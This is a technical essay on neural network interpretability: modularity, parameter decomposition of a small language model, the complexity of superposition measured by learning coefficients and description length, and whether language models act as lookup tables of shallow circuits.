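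Suppose two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, each have mean zero and range from −1 to 1. A neuron that encodes only one of them needs a bias of 1 to stay non-negative. A mixed neuron that computes s₁ + s₂ needs a bias of 2 if both variables can be −1 at once. The rest of the energy is the same either way, so only the squared biases matter. They total 1 + 1 = 2 for the two specialised neurons and 4 for the mixed one. But if the two variables are never very low together, so that their sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1.2. Its squared bias is then 1.44, so mixing uses less energy, as it does whenever the mixed neuron's bias is below √2, or about 1.41.

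For two variables, the exact condition is that neurons specialise if, for all non-zero weights w₁ and w₂,

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂ · mean(s₁s₂) > (w₁ · min s₁)² + (w₂ · min s₂)².

Both variables have mean zero, with signs chosen so that each variable's lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The minima are taken over the data points, so a single data point in a corner of the range can determine the outcome. The condition always holds if the data include every combination of extreme values, even if the variables are correlated.

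Dorrell and colleagues found the same pattern in non-linear networks. In one task, a network received an image with one bright pixel and had to output the region containing the pixel and the pixel's position within that region. Removing corner combinations from the training data made the neurons mixed, but removing the whole diagonal did not.

This theory assumes more neurons than variables, the opposite of superposition, but it suggests that sparsity alone does not give neurons a reason to mix features. Independent features that are each either on or off meet the condition however rare they are, since all four combinations of any two features eventually occur. Each feature should get its own neurons if there are enough neurons and training penalises activity. The penalties matter because, in the pixel task, neurons did not specialise without the constraints on energy and sign, even when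 the two variables were independent.

Older evidence suggests a weaker tendency in ordinary networks. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by Filan and colleagues that neurons in trained image classifiers form more distinct clusters, judged by the weights between them, than neurons in comparable random networks. But clusters of neurons can't reveal circuits that share neurons.

### Changing the basis

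Neurons are only one set of axes for a layer's activation space, and modules that look mixed along those axes may separate along others. In 2024 Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the interaction basis as a better set. It uses two matrices for each layer. If h is the layer's activations and g_k is the gradient of output k with respect to h, the matrices are

G = the average over inputs of h hᵀ,

M = the average over inputs of g₁g₁ᵀ + g₂g₂ᵀ + …

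G measures how strongly the layer is active along each direction, and M measures how much each direction affects the outputs. The first step is whitening, which rotates the space to the principal axes of G, drops any axis with no activity, and rescales the others until activity is equal in every direction. The second step rotates the space again to make M diagonal, which preserves the whitening because activity that is equal in every direction stays equal under any rotation. Finally, the method drops directions that have no effect on the outputs and scales the others by the size of their effect.

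The two rounds of dropping remove the degeneracy that comes from dependent activations and dependent gradients. For example, if the activations of 100 neurons span only 80 dimensions, and 20 of those have no effect on later layers, the new basis has 60 directions. In a linear network, a version of the method based on the next layer also makes each direction affect only one direction in that layer, so even a dense linear network splits into separate chains.

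The basis can't hold more features than the layer has dimensions, because an n-by-n matrix has at most n independent eigenvectors. The pentagon network, for example, has five features in two dimensions. If they are equally common and equally important, then by symmetry both G and M are multiples of the identity matrix. Whitening then changes only the scale, and M is already diagonal in every orthogonal basis, so the method returns an arbitrary pair of perpendicular directions.

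*The Local Interaction Basis* tested the version based on effects one layer ahead. The study measured how strongly each direction influences each direction in the next layer, represented the results as a graph, and ran a standard clustering algorithm to find modules. The algorithm used the logarithms of the connection strengths, in line with the degeneracy argument.

Modular addition should be an easy case because networks usually solve it with waves of a few frequencies, and different frequencies hardly need to interact. In the clearest of five trained networks, after some tuning, the detected modules mostly matched the frequencies. The match was worse in the other four, and the study concluded that its search for modules was unreliable.

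The method did better on a small image classifier with two hidden layers of 60 neurons. Keeping only 25 connections between each pair of layers left accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In each layer, the basis contained one direction that separated animals from vehicles. When the researchers set the value along this direction to the average for the correct group, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, so the classifier seems to use the direction to tell animals from vehicles.

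In GPT-2 small, the study's method could remove 80% to 95% of the connections before the loss rose by 0.1, but ordinary principal components did nearly as well. The remaining connections were still dense, most directions had no clear meaning, and there was no sign of modules. The study suggests that the limit of one feature per dimension may be the cause. That is plausible, but the negative result is weak evidence either way, because the same search had failed to find modules in modular addition, where there was good reason to expect them.

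### Splitting the weights

The activations of n neurons have at most n linearly independent directions, but an n-by-n weight matrix has n² entries, so it can be the sum of far more than n simple pieces without any piece being a linear combination of the others.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, developed attribution-based parameter decomposition on this idea. It writes a network's full list of parameters as a sum of components,

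θ* = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

and trains the components to meet three conditions. They must add up to the original parameters. On any one input, a few of them must be enough to reproduce the network's output. And each one should be simple, which means that its matrices have low rank. (A matrix of rank one reads a single direction and writes to a single direction.) The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, then runs the network again with only the top few.

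In the pentagon network, the natural components are the five columns of W, one per feature. If only feature 1 is active, encoding the input uses only the first column. Splitting W into its two rows would give fewer components, but encoding almost any feature would use both. Standard matrix methods such as singular value decomposition can't find the five columns because they return at most as many components as the rank of W, which is two.

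The method found the columns, but its components were about 11% too short. It was also expensive, since every component is as large as the whole network, and it was sensitive to the number of components allowed per input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems by splitting each matrix into rank-one pieces from the start:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ.

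For each input, a small trained function gives every piece c an importance g_c between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by a random number between g_c and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays the same and a piece with importance 0 can shrink by any amount. Training minimises the sum of three terms: the squared difference between W and the sum of the pieces, the change in output under random shrinking, and a penalty on the importances. The penalty pushes the importances towards zero, and the second term raises them where shrinking a piece would change the output.

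| Test network | Attribution-based method | Stochastic method |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions: length of components relative to true columns | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions: the same ratio | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 100 ReLUs on 50 neurons: input weights | 100 components | 100 components |
| 100 ReLUs on 50 neurons: output weights | 100 components | 1 component of rank 50 |

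The last two rows are for the network with a residual connection. This network probably does not compute in superposition, but it is still a useful test because several functions share each neuron. The stochastic method gave each function its own input weights but kept the output weights as one block that the network needs for every function. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the earlier split of the output weights was a mistake caused by a poor setting.

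A second test supports this reading. When an identity matrix was inserted into the middle of the pentagon network, the method found five components for W and only two for the identity matrix, although it could have used more. So the method doesn't simply assign one component to each feature. For the modularity argument, this means that circuits can have separate weights in one layer and shared weights in the next.

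### Decomposing a language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied an improved version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use after training. On average, the model needed 205 of those 9,972 pieces, or about 2%, at each position in a text.

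The next table shows how well the pieces reproduce the model. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the model had used when it reached the same loss as the pieces.

| Version of the model | Loss on new text | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unimportant pieces removed | 2.94 | 12% |

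The 205 pieces therefore account for most of the model's behaviour, but the part they miss is large when measured in compute.

There are also fewer pieces than one might expect from a model full of circuits in superposition. Each of the 24 matrices has a rank of at most 768, so singular value decomposition could return up to 18,432 pieces, nearly twice as many as the model uses. The low total fits Bushnaq's earlier remark that he rarely finds more components than neurons, though individual matrices may still have more than 768 pieces.

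Some pieces may hold more than one circuit. The paper's example is the ping-pong construction. If eight rank-one circuits write to the same place but read from different ones, their sum is u(v₁ + … + v₈)ᵀ, which also has rank one. The method could therefore treat all eight as a single piece without increasing total importance.

To discourage this, the new version adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of positions where a piece is important. If a piece has importance 1 at N positions, the penalty is proportional to N·log₂(1 + N). For eight circuits that are each active at 1,000 positions, the penalty is about 80,000 if they are separate pieces and 104,000 if they are one piece. The researchers still saw signs that some pieces combined two unrelated computations, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs.

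The other main change is a stricter test of which pieces are unimportant. One piece might raise an output by the same amount that another lowers it, so that removing both has no effect but removing only one changes the output. Random shrinking can miss this when there are many pieces. Suppose 10,000 supposedly unimportant pieces each change an output by 0.01, half of them raising it and half lowering it. Shrinking them all at random typically moves the output by about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel. Removing only the pieces that raise the output lowers it by 50.

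The new method therefore also searches for the most damaging combination of removals and trains the pieces to withstand it. The pieces withstood only a short search. The divergence between the damaged model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps.

This failure may mean that the pieces are wrong, or that they are right but leak into each other slightly, as circuits in superposition should. A long enough search can make thousands of small leaks add up when they would normally cancel. The paper says that complete resistance to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable. But the leaks matter for modularity under either explanation, because many weak links can constrain a network as much as a few strong ones.

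### Do the components' free directions add up?

The degeneracy argument requires directions that are free on all the training data, whereas these methods look for directions that are free on some of it. Braun and colleagues make this distinction when they compare their method with singular learning theory. If removing a component changes the model's output at 2% of positions, the component's strength counts as an effective parameter once the loss resolution is fine enough, so listing the components does not give a list of free directions.

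The pentagon decomposes about as well as one could hope, into five components, with one important component for each active feature. But when only one feature is ever active, the network's only free direction rotates all five arrows together, so no component has a free direction of its own. The components constrain each other's angles through the small signals that leak from an active feature to its neighbours' outputs. Those leaks can be negligible in a test that removes components, but they still determine λ.

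In the ping-pong construction, by contrast, each circuit has its own free directions and these add up, so either outcome is possible when circuits share neurons.

We can't tell the two cases apart by counting the components in use per input. Suppose the network needs each of two components on 2.1% of inputs, and a small change to either one shifts the output by 1 on those inputs. Each change alone adds 0.021 to the behavioural loss. For separate modules, making both changes would add 0.042.

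| When the network needs the two components | Loss if the shifts have the same sign | Loss if they have opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same input | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Independently | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Always on the same inputs | 0.084 | 0 |

All three rows have the same average number of components in use. In the last row the two components interact as strongly as possible, and the interaction creates a free direction that neither component has alone. So strong interaction doesn't always make a network less degenerate.

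Even at 2%, a piece of the language model that is important at some position shares that position with about 204 others. Many of these must work together, since *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* explains particular behaviours by tracing how pieces in different layers feed into one another. A module in the sense of the original argument would be a group of such pieces. The paper includes a method for grouping them, but its authors rarely used it because they could usually interpret the pieces one at a time.

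Shrinking a piece also tests only changes to its overall strength, which is one of the 1,535 numbers that can vary in a rank-one piece of a 768-by-768 matrix. Suppose the piece is unimportant on some input because the activations are perpendicular to the direction it reads. Changing the direction it writes to then has no effect on that input, but tilting the direction it reads could switch the piece on.

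A more direct test would change two groups of pieces in arbitrary directions, first separately and then together, and compare the effects on the loss at a stated resolution. If the separate effects add up to the joint effect for nearly all changes, the two groups are modules in the sense the argument requires, even if they share neurons. Supporting the argument itself would also require comparing networks that perform equally well but differ in how cleanly their weights divide into such groups. If the argument is right, the networks that divide more cleanly should have lower effective parameter counts.

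## Is a solution in superposition simpler or more complex overall?

We can ask how much information it takes to specify a whole network even if its parts don't separate cleanly. A solution in superposition clearly uses fewer neurons, but whether it is simpler in other respects depends on the measure. The number of bits in the parameters, the learning coefficient and the number of equivalent solutions can rank the same two networks differently.

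### The information limit

Suppose a network has to run T circuits, and each one could be any of 2^k different functions, chosen independently. Then there are 2^(kT) possible sets of circuits. Anyone with the finished network can find out which function each circuit computes by running it, so different sets need different parameters, and the parameters must hold at least kT bits. This argument doesn't depend on the number of neurons, so the limit is the same for separate modules and for circuits that share neurons. Adler and Shavit use the same kind of counting to get their lower bound, which is on the order of m′ log m′ parameters. *Some costs of superposition* argues more generally that superposition "is not magic", because a network has to give up something else to get its extra feature directions.

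Noise further increases the complexity of a solution in superposition. *Circuits in Superposition 2* concludes that the circuits' total parameter count must stay below the network's. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, a million circuits of width 10 would use all 100 million weights. The post's capacity formula divides that million by the square of the number of active circuits, which leaves 10,000 circuits if ten are active at once. With 32 active, the formula gives fewer than the 1,000 circuits that would fit without sharing neurons. This crossover point is approximate because the formula omits constants and logarithms, but a network that uses many circuits at once can still fit fewer of them by sharing neurons than by keeping them separate.

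The limit applies to information, and related circuits can contain much less information than their weights suggest. In an extreme case, the hand-coded network with 557 rotation circuits, all the circuits follow one rule and differ only in their angles. At ten bits per angle, 5,570 bits and a short description of the construction specify the whole network, although each of its weight matrices has a million entries.

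### From description length to λ

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* connects description length to the learning coefficient through a two-part message. To transmit n data points, a sender first sends a model, then the data in a code that uses the model's predictions. Sender and receiver both know the architecture, so they can agree in advance on a finite list of models that comes within ε of every model the architecture can represent. The volume of parameter settings within ε of a model determines its code length, with larger volumes giving shorter codes, as in the earlier bit counts for the strip and the disc.

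A smaller ε makes the model's code longer, but it lets the sender choose a model that predicts the data better. The best compromise sets ε in proportion to 1/n. If the architecture can represent the true source of the data exactly, the complete message then exceeds the ideal length by

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term,

where m is the multiplicity. With natural logarithms the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. In the polygon model, where each extra feature adds 3/2 to λ, an extra feature costs about 15 bits for a thousand data points and 30 bits for a million.

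A commenter on *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, an early sketch that *From SLT to AIT* has since replaced, explains the connection more directly. Each time ε halves, the region of good settings shrinks, and it takes about λ more bits to get from a setting in the larger region to one in the smaller region. For the 6-gon, with λ = 8.5, reducing ε, the permitted excess loss, from 0.01 to 0.00001 takes about ten halvings, or about 85 bits.

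For practical compression, *Compressibility Measures Complexity* derives a rule of thumb for the number of bits per weight:

b ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε),

where d is the number of weights. If every weight matters, λ is d/2, and a tolerance of 0.0001 requires about 6.6 bits per weight. If λ is only d/8, it requires about 1.7.

The researchers tested the rule on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded every weight to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5. Over a large part of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98).

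This is good evidence that the estimates track something real, but it doesn't confirm the formula. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula allows at most half a bit per weight. That is too little for any usable rounding, so the terms the formula omits must be large. The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of values. Finally, some correlation is unsurprising because both quantities being compared rise during training.

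Rounding each weight separately may also miss the savings that matter most in superposition. Suppose two weights between −1 and 1 affect the output only through their sum, which has to stay within 0.01 of 0.93. The permitted region is a thin diagonal strip that takes about 7.5 bits to specify. Rounding each weight to the nearest 0.01 takes about 7.7 bits per weight, or 15.3 in total. A free direction that involves many weights shortens a two-part code, but rounding the weights one at a time may not capture that saving.

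### Putting unused weights to work

One argument that a solution in superposition is simpler starts from the zeros in a network that doesn't use superposition. The table compares ways to compute a million chosen ANDs of 10,000 features. The last column uses Adler and Shavit's construction with all constants set to 1.

| | One neuron per AND, full matrix | One neuron per AND, unused connections removed | Superposition |
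|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 3 million | 400 million |
| Highest possible λ | 5 billion | 1.5 million | 200 million |
| Bits needed to specify the ANDs | 26 million | 26 million | 26 million |

Superposition has a much lower upper bound on λ than the full matrix, because the full matrix's zeros also count towards the bound. Removing the unused connections lowers the bound much further, but then someone has to choose the wiring before training, and the 26 million bits are in the wiring instead of the weights. An ordinary dense layer corresponds to the first column, so superposition may be simpler there as measured by λ, even though the amount of information is the same.

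### Weights that only need to be roughly right

Tolerance of error can make λ and description length differ even more. Suppose a weight w lies between −1 and 1, its input is 1, and the next step rounds the result with the staircase function of Hänni and colleagues, which gives exactly 1 for anything above 2/3. Any w above 2/3 then produces the same output. These values make up a sixth of the range, so specifying that w is among them takes 2.6 bits at every loss resolution.

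| Kind of weight | Bits at ε = 10⁻⁶ | Bits at ε = 10⁻¹² | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed by rounding | 2.6 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Exact value matters | 10 | 20 | 1/2 |

A million weights of the first kind could hold 2.6 million bits and add nothing to λ, so a network with a low λ can still contain a lot of information.

Deep networks in superposition need error correction more than modular ones do, and they may have lower learning coefficients for this reason alone. But a modular network could also round its intermediate results and get the same benefit. The effect should also be smaller in language models, where features may take continuous values and the measured error correction is weak.

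### How many codes would do equally well?

A network that can arrange its circuits in many different ways has more good parameter settings. If M separate regions contain equally good solutions, and each has a volume of c·ε^λ, the logarithm of the total volume is

log M + log c + λ log ε.

The number of solutions adds a constant and doesn't change λ.

The 50-neuron network that computes 100 ReLUs gives an idea of how large this constant could be. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that designed codes with five neurons per feature worked almost as well as the trained code. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five neurons out of 50. If each of the 100 features could be assigned any five neurons independently, log M would be 100 × log 2,118,760, or about 1,460 nats.

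This figure is an illustrative upper bound because it includes codes in which several features use the same five neurons, and codes with large overlaps, which do noticeably worse. If each neuron must belong to exactly ten features' codes, a standard approximation gives about 1,360 nats. The network has 10,000 weights, so λ is at most 5,000, and for a million data points λ log n is at most about 69,000 nats. The log of the number of codes is therefore about 2% of the largest possible λ term.

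Some of that 2% doesn't come from superposition. The solution that computes only half the functions also has many versions, because any 50 of the functions can be assigned to the 50 neurons in any order. That gives 100 × 99 × … × 51 versions, or about 215 nats. Subtracting this leaves a gain from superposition of at most about 1,240 nats.

The half-solution has no advantage in the learning coefficient λ itself. The weights of its ignored functions must all stay at zero, so only the 50 rescalings (one per neuron) are free, and λ is (10,000 − 50)/2 = 4,975. The solution in superposition also has at least those 50 free directions, so its λ can't be higher. The two solutions could still differ at a finite loss resolution, because some weights may have effects too small to count.

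With λ tied, the comparison depends on log c as well as the 1,240 nats. The value of log c depends on how steeply the loss rises along each of the 9,950 constrained directions. If the range along each direction were on average just 13% wider in the half-solution, that would cancel the 1,240 nats. The number of equivalent codes is therefore weak evidence that superposition is simpler.

The count also depends on how a network shares its neurons. In the AND network from *Compressed Computation*, every neuron contributes to every output, so there are no small sets of neurons to choose. But its input weights take two values in no visible pattern. If a quarter of the 100,000 input weights have one value and the rest the other, and every arrangement works, log M is about 56,000 nats. This is also an upper bound, and most of those arrangements look like random weights.

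### Programs and parameter volume

The shortest program for a network can be far shorter than its description by volume. A short program could generate a suitable code for the 50-neuron network and fill in the three numbers that set its weights. But the architecture has a separate parameter for every weight, so repeating the same value thousands of times doesn't increase the volume.

*Proof idea SLT to AIT* tries to connect the two kinds of description. It considers networks that feed their output back in as input, so they can simulate a general-purpose computer whose program is stored in the weights. A shorter program leaves more storage weights unused. If those weights are free to vary, the program takes up a larger volume of weight space, so a learner that starts with no preference among weights will still prefer short programs.

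A commenter on the post objected to its suggestion that λ is roughly program length. Unused program bits do create free directions, and Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge used this in 2021 to put an upper bound on the learning coefficient of a Turing machine's code in terms of its length. But error correction can push λ below the number of bits in use, as in the rounding example. The post's author agreed that the wording was somewhat misleading.

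Even the upper limit was hard to make tight. In the version the author gave in the discussion, each bit of program used 9/2 + 5d/2 parameters, where d is the width of the network's residual stream. For a width of 1,000, that is about 2,500 parameters per bit. *From SLT to AIT*, the finished post, explains in a footnote that it is difficult to let unused parameters take any value without interfering with the computation. Leakage between circuits causes the same difficulty in superposition.

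The finished post therefore leaves the relationship open. Bushnaq thinks a learner over programs can probably match a learner over networks, though it must also describe the architecture, because a program can simulate a network. He thinks a learner over networks can't always match a learner over programs, because some architectures can't simulate a computer. He has not been able to prove that language models that write out their reasoning can do so.

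### Inputs that training never covered

What the finished post does prove is a limit on the errors of a Bayesian learner. For any parameter setting w* and any tolerance ε, the learner's total expected error over N predictions, in bits, is at most

C(w*, ε) + N·ε + the total expected error of w*.

Here C is the description length in bits, based on the region of settings whose log-probabilities stay within ε of those of w* on every possible input. The proof starts from the fact that a Bayesian learner averages over all settings, so ignoring those outside this region can only lower the probability the learner gives to the data. Every setting inside the region gives the data at least 2^(−Nε) times the probability that w* does.

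For example, suppose there are 100 parameters, each of which must stay within a fraction ε of its range. Then C is 100·log₂(1/ε). For 10,000 predictions, the best choice of ε is about 0.014, which gives 612 bits for C and 144 bits for N·ε. The learner's total error therefore exceeds that of w* by at most 756 bits, or less than 0.08 bits per prediction.

Unlike the usual results in singular learning theory, this bound still holds when the inputs change after training. However, C depends on the worst input, whereas the volume that defines λ depends on an average. This matters a lot for circuits in superposition, because an average gives little weight to interactions between circuits that are rarely active together. The worst case includes an input on which two such circuits are both active, and possibly one on which thousands are, so sparsity no longer keeps the interactions' contribution small.

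Bushnaq notes that we can leave out inputs that are certain never to occur. If at most ten circuits are ever active at once, C only has to cover combinations of up to ten. Within those, a rare combination counts as much as a common one. A network in superposition may therefore be considerably more complex when measured by C than by λ, whereas separate modules have no interference to preserve. *From SLT to AIT* leaves open how much larger C tends to be in practice.

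### Special-purpose circuits or one general algorithm

These accounts are relevant to whether a network should learn many special-purpose circuits or one general algorithm. Suppose a special-purpose circuit takes 1,000 bits to specify and saves 2 bits of prediction error each time the network needs it. After 500 uses, it has saved as many bits as it took to specify. Circuits for 1,000 such cases would take a million bits in total. If a general algorithm could handle all 1,000 cases with the same saving per use, and took 20,000 bits to specify, it would reach that point after 10,000 uses in total, or an average of ten per case.

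Superposition doesn't change these numbers, because sharing neurons doesn't reduce the bits each circuit needs. But it lets more circuits fit into a layer, as long as few are active at once. A shortage of neurons is therefore a weaker reason for a network to learn the general algorithm than it would be without superposition, though the difference in description length remains.

A memorised solution can take far more bits to describe than a general one. For addition modulo 113, a table of all 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits, and the number of answers grows with the square of the modulus. A program that adds two numbers and takes the remainder stays almost the same length for any modulus. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* suggests that compression tests could distinguish memorised solutions from general ones, since memorising should use a larger fraction of the weights. Its main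 experiments track language models through training and don't test this directly.

A Bayesian learner would eventually prefer the general algorithm if both fit the data equally well, but gradient descent might not find it. A commenter on *LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, suggests that because each update improves the network on particular training examples, gradient descent may favour circuits that help with those examples over a general method that helps only once all its parts are in place. The commenter presents this as an unpolished idea, and the preference need not be permanent, since some networks memorise addition before they generalise.

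### Are language models lookup tables of circuits?

*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits* proposes that language models consist largely of special-purpose circuits. A model would hold a very large collection of short, error-correcting circuits in superposition and use another shallow computation to select among them. The output of one circuit could also serve as the input of another. The post offers this as an explanation for why models are so capable without relentlessly pursuing goals. It also cites how models often seem to try one strategy after another, making little use of earlier failures.

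The author guesses that a trillion-parameter model contains fewer than a quadrillion circuits, but calls this extremely speculative. If so, safety training could check nearly all of them and weaken or remove the bad ones.

One commenter objected that the post greatly overestimates how much computation in superposition is possible, because the circuits have to fit into the weights as well as the neurons. At 16 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters hold 16 trillion bits, which is 0.016 bits for each of the quadrillion circuits the post guessed. If each circuit takes 100 parameters' worth of information, at most 10 billion independent circuits fit.

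The post mentions that the number of circuits might grow exponentially with a network's width, but adds that this would read too much into a result about nearly perpendicular directions. *Circuits in Superposition 2* gives separate formulas for storing values and for running circuits, and only the formula for storing values is exponential. One example uses groups of ten values or circuits of width 10, with ten active at once and all constants set to 1.

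| Width of the network | Groups of values it can store | Circuits it can run |
|---|---|---|
| 12,288 (as in GPT-3) | 470,000 | 15,000 |
| 24,576 | 2 trillion | 60,000 |

A quadrillion could be a reasonable number if it counts combinations of circuits. If a model uses one of 1,000 circuits at each of five steps, it has only 5,000 circuits but 1,000⁵, or a quadrillion, possible routes through them. The information limit allows this because the routes share circuits. But training can't adjust each route separately, and checking all 5,000 circuits would not check every combination of them.

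The commenter who raised the problem of weights expects something like this. They agree that models probably contain many shallow circuits, but think the circuits are much shorter than the post assumes and that each one's output determines which runs next. The post estimates depth from whole matrix multiplications, where adding 12,288 numbers in pairs takes 14 rounds, but a circuit that uses only 100 of those numbers needs seven. The commenter thinks a large enough system of such circuits could still behave very much like an agent.

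Other commenters objected that simple logic gates can be combined into any program, so the shallowness of the parts doesn't limit what the whole can do. They also found it unclear what it would mean for a circuit that adds two numbers to be safe or unsafe by itself. The post acknowledges that long written reasoning allows far more sequential steps and that the post hasn't worked out the consequences. It treats each written token as a bottleneck of about ten bits, but commenters pointed out that later steps can also read the model's internal states from earlier positions.

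Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues' decomposition of a 67-million-parameter language model supports part of the picture. The model had about 10,000 pieces in use. At the same ratio, a trillion-parameter model would have about 150 million, though there is no strong reason to expect the ratio to hold. The pieces also fed into one another across layers, which fits the commenter's version better than a table of complete, independent circuits.

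A large number of special-purpose circuits also does not rule out general algorithms. *Against LLM reductionism* objects to calling language models "just" lookup tables, and cites evidence that they can learn general algorithms and use representations of the world. Another commenter on the lookup-table post expects some deep generalisation alongside an enormous number of shallow circuits. The post's author replied that shallow circuits can generalise too, and gave the example that a network with a single layer of attention can learn modular addition.

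*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) separately claims that a model succeeds at a task only if its training data contained sufficiently similar tasks. This claim is easier to test because it concerns behaviour instead of circuits. If it is right, a task's rarity should predict failure better for models than for people, for instance when someone slightly changes the rules of chess. The calculation with 500 uses gives a similar prediction for special-purpose circuits, since a case that appears fewer than 500 times doesn't justify its own circuit. But a general algorithm could cover the same rare case with almost no extra complexity, so good performance on altered rules would be evidence that a model had learned one.
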